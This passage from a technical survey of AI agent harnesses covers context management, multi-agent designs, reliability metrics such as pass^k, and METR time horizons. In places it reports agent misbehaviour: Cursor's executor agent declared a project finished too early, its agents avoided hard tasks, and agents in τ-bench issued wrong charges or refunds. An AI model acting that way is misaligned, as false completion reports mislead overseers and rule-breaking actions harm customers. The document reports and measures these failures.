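| What stayed in the context | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Four latest messages | 22.0% |
| Four latest messages and the plan | 20.7% |
| Four latest messages, with occasional plan reminders | 24.7% |

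Keeping the plan did not help. A plan to search the cabinets is little use to an agent that no longer has a record of which ones it has opened. The researchers did not save the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate confidence intervals, but the gap between the full history and the other conditions is large. This gap supports Anthropic's practice of storing a progress log and the Git history alongside the list of features.

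### Learning what to keep

Two papers from November 2026 train models to decide what stays in the context. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, separate the agent's progress from the evidence it has collected. The agent maintains a short record of finished work, remaining work and the next step. The harness stores all observations outside the context and splits them into small pieces, such as individual database records. A small trained model then selects the pieces to show the agent before each action:

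W = P ∪ {u : p(u) ≥ τ}

P contains the most relevant older pieces that fit within a token budget. The selector also estimates p(u), the probability that the agent will use piece u in its next action, and adds any remaining piece whose p(u) reaches a threshold τ. In one task, an agent that had to pay its user's coworkers found their records at step 9 but had to refill the account first. CarryOn brought the records back at step 33, when the agent needed the account identifiers.

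Across three benchmarks and three models, CarryOn's average success rate was 75.7%, compared with 69.0% for the best competing method and 62.4% for giving the agent its full history. Keeping the full history is therefore not always the safest choice, but selecting poorly from it can be much worse. On the AppWorld benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 43.5% of tasks with its full history, 79.8% with CarryOn, and 11.9% with a simpler retrieval method. The researchers trained a separate selector for each benchmark using successful runs on similar tasks, so a company would need such examples from its own work.

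Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained an agent to write its own notes. The agent answers questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens, with no more than 20,000 in its context at once. It searches the book, reads passages, and can write a note at any time about its findings, mistakes and next steps. In the simplest version, when the context window fills up, the harness clears everything except the task, the tool instructions and the notes.

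Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 36.9% to 67.8%, but notes account for only part of the gain. A version trained to answer within a single context window reached 55.0%, so much of the gain came from learning to search books well.

GPT-5.5 scored 56.7% with the whole book in its context but only 13.1% in the same harness, where it never wrote a note in the 337 questions it received, although its instructions described the tool. GLM-5.3, a much larger open model than Qwen3-8B, also failed to write valid notes in trial runs, yet it scored 69.3% in the harness. A strong model can therefore do well without this kind of note, but GPT-5.5's result suggests that a model may perform badly in a harness that doesn't suit it.

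*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes VISTA, a harness that shows the model how many tokens each part of its context uses and how much room remains. The model can move parts to an archive and read them again later. VISTA needs no training, and with Gemini 3 Flash it solved 38 of 75 tasks on a benchmark of very long runs, compared with 17 for ReAct. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that models rarely retrieved stored outputs. In VISTA, the model chooses what to archive and writes a summary of it, which may make it more likely to keep track of the material.

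### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of how much a harness can change a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results in two harnesses at different reasoning-effort settings. The table rounds costs to the nearest $1,000.

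| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap was 45 points. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

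The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. Astra used these notes for rules, positions and unfinished plans, often in its own compact notation. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

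OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. The official harness kept the past moves and brief notes of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but discarded its reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

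ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

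A gap this large is unlikely in most coding work, because a coding agent can reread its files, while a player who forgets how a game works has to learn it again by experiment. Also, only one of the two harnesses kept the model's reasoning, and coding products such as Codex already keep it.

### Open-source harnesses

Several open-source harnesses run the same models. Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* compared the source code of four of them in November 2026, starting from TinyAgent, a teaching example of about 600 lines.

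| Harness | Main use | Distinctive design |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | Coding | Minimal core |
| OpenCode | Coding | One server shared by different user interfaces |
| Hermes | Personal assistant | Adds skills it has learned to its memory |
| OpenClaw | Personal assistant | Connects to more than 30 chat channels |

All four can read, edit and run code. Hermes and OpenClaw also have personal memory and can start work at scheduled times, so they need to store more between sessions than a program that handles one coding task.

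Pi's minimal design makes it easier to find out why an agent didn't follow its plan. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), Pi's developer complains that other harnesses add text to the model's input without showing the user. He wanted to inspect everything the model received and to have a clearly documented record of each session. With such a record, a developer can check whether the plan was missing from the context or was there but the model didn't follow it.

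There is much less evidence about which design works best. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test of one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, where success ranged from 68% to 88%. The best and worst harnesses differed by five tasks, and some of that difference could be chance. The best harness may also depend on the model. Fan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best in one harness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

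## Anthropic's research system: one planner, many workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research feature in the Claude assistant. An *orchestrator* divides a goal into parts and gives each to a *subagent*, a separate model instance with its own context window. Several subagents can work at once, whereas Rajasekaran's three agents worked on one application in turn.

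In one test, Anthropic asked a single agent and a multi-agent system to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed to find the answer, while the multi-agent system divided the search among subagents and found it.

### One query from start to finish

For a question like this, the system goes through five steps:

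1. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, works out an approach and saves its plan outside the context, which the harness cuts off at 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subagents and writes each one a brief.
3. Each subagent runs its own agent loop. It searches, judges the results, looks for gaps and refines its next search, then returns its findings.
4. The orchestrator combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it creates more subagents or changes the plan.
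5. When the research is complete, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents and attaches a source to each claim.

Anthropic found that a brief needs four parts. For the board-member question, one might look like this (the details are invented).

| Part of the brief | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | List the current board members of the ten companies below |
| Output format | Company, name, role, address of the source page |
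| Tools and sources | Web search; prefer company pages and regulatory filings |
| Limits | Only these ten companies; no former directors |

The orchestrator usually starts three to five subagents together, and each can make three or more tool calls at once. Anthropic says working in parallel this way cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. LLMCompiler also runs independent calls in parallel. Each of its tasks is a fixed tool call, whereas a subagent can change its searches as it reads.

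The orchestrator never receives most of what the subagents read. This keeps its context small, but a fact missing from a subagent's summary is lost to the rest of the system. For long results such as code or reports, Anthropic recommends that subagents save the work to a file and send back only a reference to it.

In the version Anthropic described, the orchestrator waited for each batch of subagents to finish before continuing. It could not redirect a subagent that had gone wrong, the subagents could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could delay the entire query.

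### The gain and its cost

Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the two scores, so the rise could have been from 20% to 38% or from 40% to 76%, for example.

The system also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

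Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the larger token budget rather than the division of labour. Testing a single agent with the same budget would have separated the two effects, but Anthropic reports no such test. Separate context windows make a large budget easier to use, since one agent would need compaction or resets to read as much. A better model can also replace some of the extra tokens. Anthropic gained more by upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than by doubling the older model's token budget.

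### Early failures

Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for a simple query. The agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with constant updates. The orchestrator's instructions to subagents were also too short. When it wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

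Anthropic dealt with these problems mostly by changing the instructions. It told the orchestrator to write the four-part briefs and gave it rules for how much effort a query deserves:

- A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.
- Complex research may need more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

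Under these rules, the train errand would go to a single agent, and the four calls in the ReAct transcript would be about right.

Anthropic also instructed the agents to start with short, broad searches, because they tended to write long queries that returned few results. Human testers noticed that the agents chose pages optimised for search engines over academic papers, so Anthropic added guidance on source quality. It does not report how much each instruction helped, and it warns that a small change to the orchestrator can alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably.

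### Cognition's objection

The day before Anthropic's report came out, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) describes a hypothetical orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine the two.

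Yan argues that copying the user's request into both briefs would not be enough. By the time an orchestrator divides a task, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user and read some files, and any detail in them may affect what the request means. He therefore recommends sharing an agent's full history instead of individual messages.

Subagents that work at the same time can still produce conflicting work, even if each has the full history. Each action involves unstated decisions, such as the bird's drawing style, and agents that can't see each other's work may decide differently. Yan's default is a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to compact the history.

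The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that tasks with many dependencies between agents are a poor fit for multi-agent systems. Yan approved of the subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time, they usually answered questions about the code instead of writing it, so they could keep long investigations out of the main agent's context without making conflicting changes.

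Ten months later, Cognition revised its position. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes setups that now work for the company, in which several agents contribute to a task "while writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent changes the code.

In one of them, a review agent examines each *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, that Devin has written. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which departs from the 2025 advice to share everything. Yan thinks this is because models reason less well in a long context, and because a reviewer without the user's instructions is freer to question those instructions. The coding agent, which has the instructions, then filters the findings. Yan gives no figures for false alarms or for a reviewer that shares the context, so the size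 of the benefit is unknown. The result is consistent with the test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, in which a critic that shared the agent's history failed.

In the second arrangement, a cheaper model can consult a more expensive one when a task gets difficult. Cognition was disappointed with the results when its own SWE-1.5 was the cheaper model, because SWE-1.5 was poor at identifying when it needed help and writing the right questions. The arrangement worked well between Claude and GPT models, where the choice depended on which model suited a particular piece of work.

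Devin can now also manage a large project by dividing it among other copies of itself, which is close to what Yan had advised against. Cognition found it harder than expected to make this work coherently. The managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and they left out information as if their subagents already had it. By default, subagents did not pass on findings relevant to the others. Yan still considers unstructured networks of agents that negotiate with each other mostly a distraction.

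### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has tested the case that Yan considers hardest, with hundreds of agents writing to the same codebase. In its first report, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin writes that the agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and produced more than a million lines of code.

The first design had no planner. Agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock stopped two agents from editing it at once. Some agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents produced only as much as two or three. Replacing the lock with a check for conflicting edits partly fixed this, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the whole project.

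Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, goes through the designs that followed.

| Design | Problem |
|---|---|
| A planner writes the full plan, an executor hands tasks to workers, and a judge decides whether to run another round | The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan could not change until the next round |
| One executor plans, hands out tasks, reviews and merges the work | With so many duties, it stopped at random, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early |
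| Planners create tasks, pass parts of their area to subplanners, and never write code; workers carry out the tasks | Some conflicts and errors remain |

In Cursor's final design, each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a note with the result and any concerns or surprises. The planner can respond to each note as it arrives, so it doesn't have to wait the way the planner in Anthropic's research system does.

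At first, Cursor had another agent check and merge all the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it, so Lin removed it. He also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Without this requirement, the error rate stayed small and steady, and the system reached about 1,000 saved changes an hour. Lin suggests having an agent regularly copy the code and clean up the copy before release.

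This shows that many agents can write code in parallel without the project collapsing, contrary to what Yan's 2025 argument suggested. It is much weaker evidence that the approach works well. Lin describes the browser as research that Cursor never meant outsiders to use, and he doesn't compare its quality or cost with what fewer agents would have produced. Yan also points out that such demonstrations have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

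### A comparison with controlled budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the kind of comparison that the three companies' reports lack. (They are a different group from the one behind LLMCompiler.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same tools and task prompts in five arrangements:

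- *Single agent*: one model works alone.
- *Independent*: three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- *Centralised*: an orchestrator directs three subagents over up to five rounds.
- *Decentralised*: three agents debate for three rounds and reach a consensus.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs subagents that can also exchange some messages directly.

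The table gives average success rates in per cent for the first four arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts in web pages | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| WorkBench: office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
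| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 | – |
| PlanCraft: making objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

In relative terms, an orchestrator improved performance on financial analysis by 80.8% and reduced it on Minecraft crafting by 50.3%. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, using several agents made almost no difference (−0.3%). The results from the two coding benchmarks are the least certain, because each used only 20 tasks.

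The researchers looked at the agents' records to explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned one subagent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third subagent's work was necessary. In financial analysis, one subagent could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and together they covered more than a single agent did in the same time.

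Kim and colleagues limited the total number of steps in the Minecraft test, so each subagent had fewer steps and used some of them for messages. The drop in performance might be smaller for a company willing to pay for more steps.

The budgets were not fully equal either. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens. But they also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised system, and that the two succeeded about equally often overall. If both results are right, the centralised system used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because messages between agents did not count towards the limit. Extra tokens may explain part of the gain in finance, as they may for Anthropic's system, but they can't explain the losses.

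### How errors spread

If three independent agents research a company and one misreads its revenue, the wrong figure goes straight into the combined answer. An orchestrator may notice that the figure conflicts with another subagent's, and debating agents can challenge it. Kim and colleagues measured this with an *error amplification factor*, which estimates from the agents' records how much extra work coordination failures caused. The last column of the table, calculated here from the success rates, shows how often each arrangement failed compared with a single agent.

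| Arrangement | Success (%) | Average turns | Error amplification | Failures relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3 | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Independent agents failed only 18% more often than a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The factor also did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for the other measures of coordination. Independent agents are also a weak baseline, since a simple majority vote might have removed some of their errors.

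Single agents left out a necessary fact from earlier in the task in 15.8–25.2% of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. Communication between agents introduced other errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid system, which had the most complicated rules for which agents communicate with each other.

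### Which tasks to divide

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the formula they fitted to their results, the main terms for adding agents are

(0.040 − 0.236P) × log(1 + n)

where n is the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression becomes negative when P exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

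They call this their most robust finding, but the exact threshold is doubtful. The estimate of 0.040 is so uncertain that it could be negative. Correcting for having only six benchmarks also weakens the evidence for the 0.236, raising the p-value from 0.004 to 0.105. The rule has better support from the two coding benchmarks, where it held for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The rule agreed roughly with later tests on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of the tasks as a single agent and 48% in its best multi-agent arrangement. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. However, choosing the best of four arrangements inflates the multi-agent results, and the full formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid system would be best for all three models.

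Single agents did about equally badly on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but adding an orchestrator helped with the first and hurt the second. A low success rate therefore isn't enough to make extra agents worthwhile. It matters more whether each subagent can do its part without knowing what the others have found or decided. Kim and colleagues inferred this from the agents' records after the tests, so it explains those results better than it predicts new ones. It also accounts for the board-member question, since looking up one company's directors doesn't require knowing another's.

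Parts of a task can depend on each other because one has to come first or because they have to match. In Minecraft, an agent needs stone before it can craft a wall, and in a graph of tool calls like LLMCompiler's, that dependence would appear as an arrow. The bird and the background in Yan's example have to match, but they have no arrow between them because either could come first. An orchestrator that considers only the order of the steps would wrongly treat them as independent.

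It could settle the shared decisions, such as the drawing style and the size of the bird, before dividing the work. A web browser suits this approach better than most software because published standards already specify much of what each part must do. But the approach still requires someone to know which decisions matter. Lin found that the first version of the browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and he blamed his initial instructions.

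## τ-bench and METR's time horizon: reliability over repeated and longer tasks

Most of the tests described so far measure the share of tasks an agent completes, usually with one attempt at each. Two agents with the same share can still differ greatly in daily use, because one may solve the same tasks every time while the other succeeds one day and fails the next. The share also depends on how long the tasks are. Researchers measure consistency over repeated attempts with pass^k, which was introduced with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The best-known measure that accounts for task length is the time horizon of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

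### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The agent talks to the customer, follows the company's written rules, and uses tools to read or change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. *CAST* (2026) describes the retail tasks as involving 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

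Suppose an agent solves task i with probability p_i, and its attempts are independent. The probability that it succeeds in all k attempts, averaged over the tasks, is

pass^k = average of p_i^k

An older measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It averages the formula given earlier for LLM-Modulo with a sound verifier:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

The table compares two imaginary agents that both complete half their tasks on a single attempt.

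| Agent | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never solves the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Pass@k is the useful figure for a coding agent whose tests can identify a successful attempt. Pass^k better suits a company with thousands of similar refund requests, because each customer gets only one attempt and the company needs nearly all of them to work. Real agents fall between the two in the table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

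The agent's true success probability on a task, p_i, is unknown, so researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the fraction of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

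In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Later benchmarks have made the conversations more varied. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in τ²-bench can also use tools, as in a technical support call where the agent has to tell someone which setting to change. τ-trait adds telecom and telehealth tasks and customers with different personalities. *T1-Bench* (2026) has requests that span several domains, with searches, bookings, changes and cancellations.

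A faulty benchmark can make an agent look unreliable. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions. An agent that handles such a task correctly may still be marked as failing every time.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and combine what it finds. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

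Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, they divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total.

| Dimension | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times and compare outcomes, actions and costs | Outcomes varied between runs for every model |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, make tools fail 20% of the time, or change data formats | Most models coped with tool failures and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
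| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules in the record of each run | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended and can go wrong in more ways. Across runs, agents usually chose the same kinds of action but took them in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents need more stable planning and execution as well as better individual choices.

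Part of the weak trend comes from how they measured consistency. For each task, they took the share of successful runs p̂ and calculated

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs gets a consistency score of 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome was the same every time. If a new model raises the success rate on a task from 0% to 80%, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

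The overall score also falls when an agent reaches the right result by different routes. That matters to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did, but less to someone who wants a correct answer. The score can therefore improve only slightly even when pass^k improves a lot.

The outcomes varied even though the researchers set the temperature of the non-reasoning models to zero to suppress random sampling. Small rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can still change the output. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran at their default temperature.

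An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues consider the same agent unacceptable where its output takes effect immediately.

### How errors add up

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, just as longer corridors did for the models in SokoBench. If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the result, its probability of success is

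pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. On a test of single steps, accuracy would rise only from 99% to 99.9%, and progress would seem to have stalled.

An agent doesn't have to avoid an error if it can repair it. If it notices and fixes a fraction r of its errors, a step does lasting damage only when it goes wrong and the repair fails, so the probability of success becomes

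[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the agent completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many. This is why observations in an agent loop are valuable, whether they come from a failing test, an error message or an external checker.

The formula assumes that repairs don't introduce new errors and that every error can be undone. If 20 of the 100 steps can't be undone, such as payments or emails, the success rate falls from 90% to about 75%. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends more caution for riskier actions. An agent can read a file with little deliberation, but a payment should require extra checks or a person's confirmation.

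Errors may not be independent, either. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this by removing the planning from a long task. They gave a model a table matching words to numbers, then told it at each turn which words to look up and add to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and made no decisions, so any failure was one of execution.

Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. The researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the history to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more of them. Larger models could carry out more steps, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem.

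Adding numbers is much simpler than building software, where an agent may notice an error because something stops working. The experiment still shows that a correct plan is not enough for a long task. It suggests that context resets like those in Anthropic's coding harness also help by removing old mistakes from the model's input, as long as the handoff doesn't repeat them.

### METR's time horizon

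Counting steps works for a running total, but there is no natural unit for a step in most jobs. METR instead measures a task by how long a human expert takes. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four stages:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead.
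2. An agent attempts each task in six independent runs.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls on longer tasks. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

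A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon does not apply to every kind of work, since METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

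The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. They conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

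### A constant rate of failure?

If each minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal error, the success rate falls by half over every further period of length h. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as an explanation of METR's results, by analogy with radioactive decay. Under his model,

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The model has only one unknown, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

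t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

METR's measurements provide a test. The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum comment that relays METR's results. The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). All figures are in minutes and come from METR's original task set.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
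|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 | 93 | 27 |

The prediction is too high for all three, and more than three times too high for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply, given how well they do on long ones.

A natural explanation is that the *hazard rate*, the risk of failing in the next minute for an agent that has not failed yet, declines as the agent gets further into a task. Ord himself came to this view in 2026, writing that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

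But tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, which produces the same pattern. Suppose that the chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of task length on half the tasks, and with every 100 minutes on the other half. As the length goes from zero to 10 minutes, the average success rate falls from 100% to 72%, a relative loss of 28%. From 100 to 110 minutes, the relative loss is only 7%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. The average hazard declines even though the hazard on each task is constant. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

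*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or equally from tasks on which the hazard rises. A β of 1 or less means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The measured values for all three models in the table meet this condition, and Claude Opus 4.5 meets it easily. The table therefore rules out a single constant hazard shared by all tasks, but not a constant hazard that differs from task to task.

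Repeated runs can help tell these possibilities apart, which connects the time horizon to pass^k. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a comparable two-hour task, since both involve two hours at the same risk. Succeeding on both short runs is harder than succeeding on the long one if most of the risk comes early in a run, and easier if most of it comes late.

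In METR's data, succeeding twice was generally easier than a constant hazard would predict. For five frontier models on the original tasks, Zhao's estimates contradict a hazard that stays level or declines on average. On the newer set of tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that separate runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which the data can't confirm. Zhao acknowledges that human time may simply be a loose measure of difficulty. Settling the question would require testing the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did.

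The same comparison shows how much requiring consistency shortens the horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) of how long a task can be for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. On average over the models, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as this. A model with a four-hour horizon would have one of about 1 hour 40 minutes under this requirement, or one hour if the hazard were constant.

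### The latest horizons and the limits of the test

METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the best models. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

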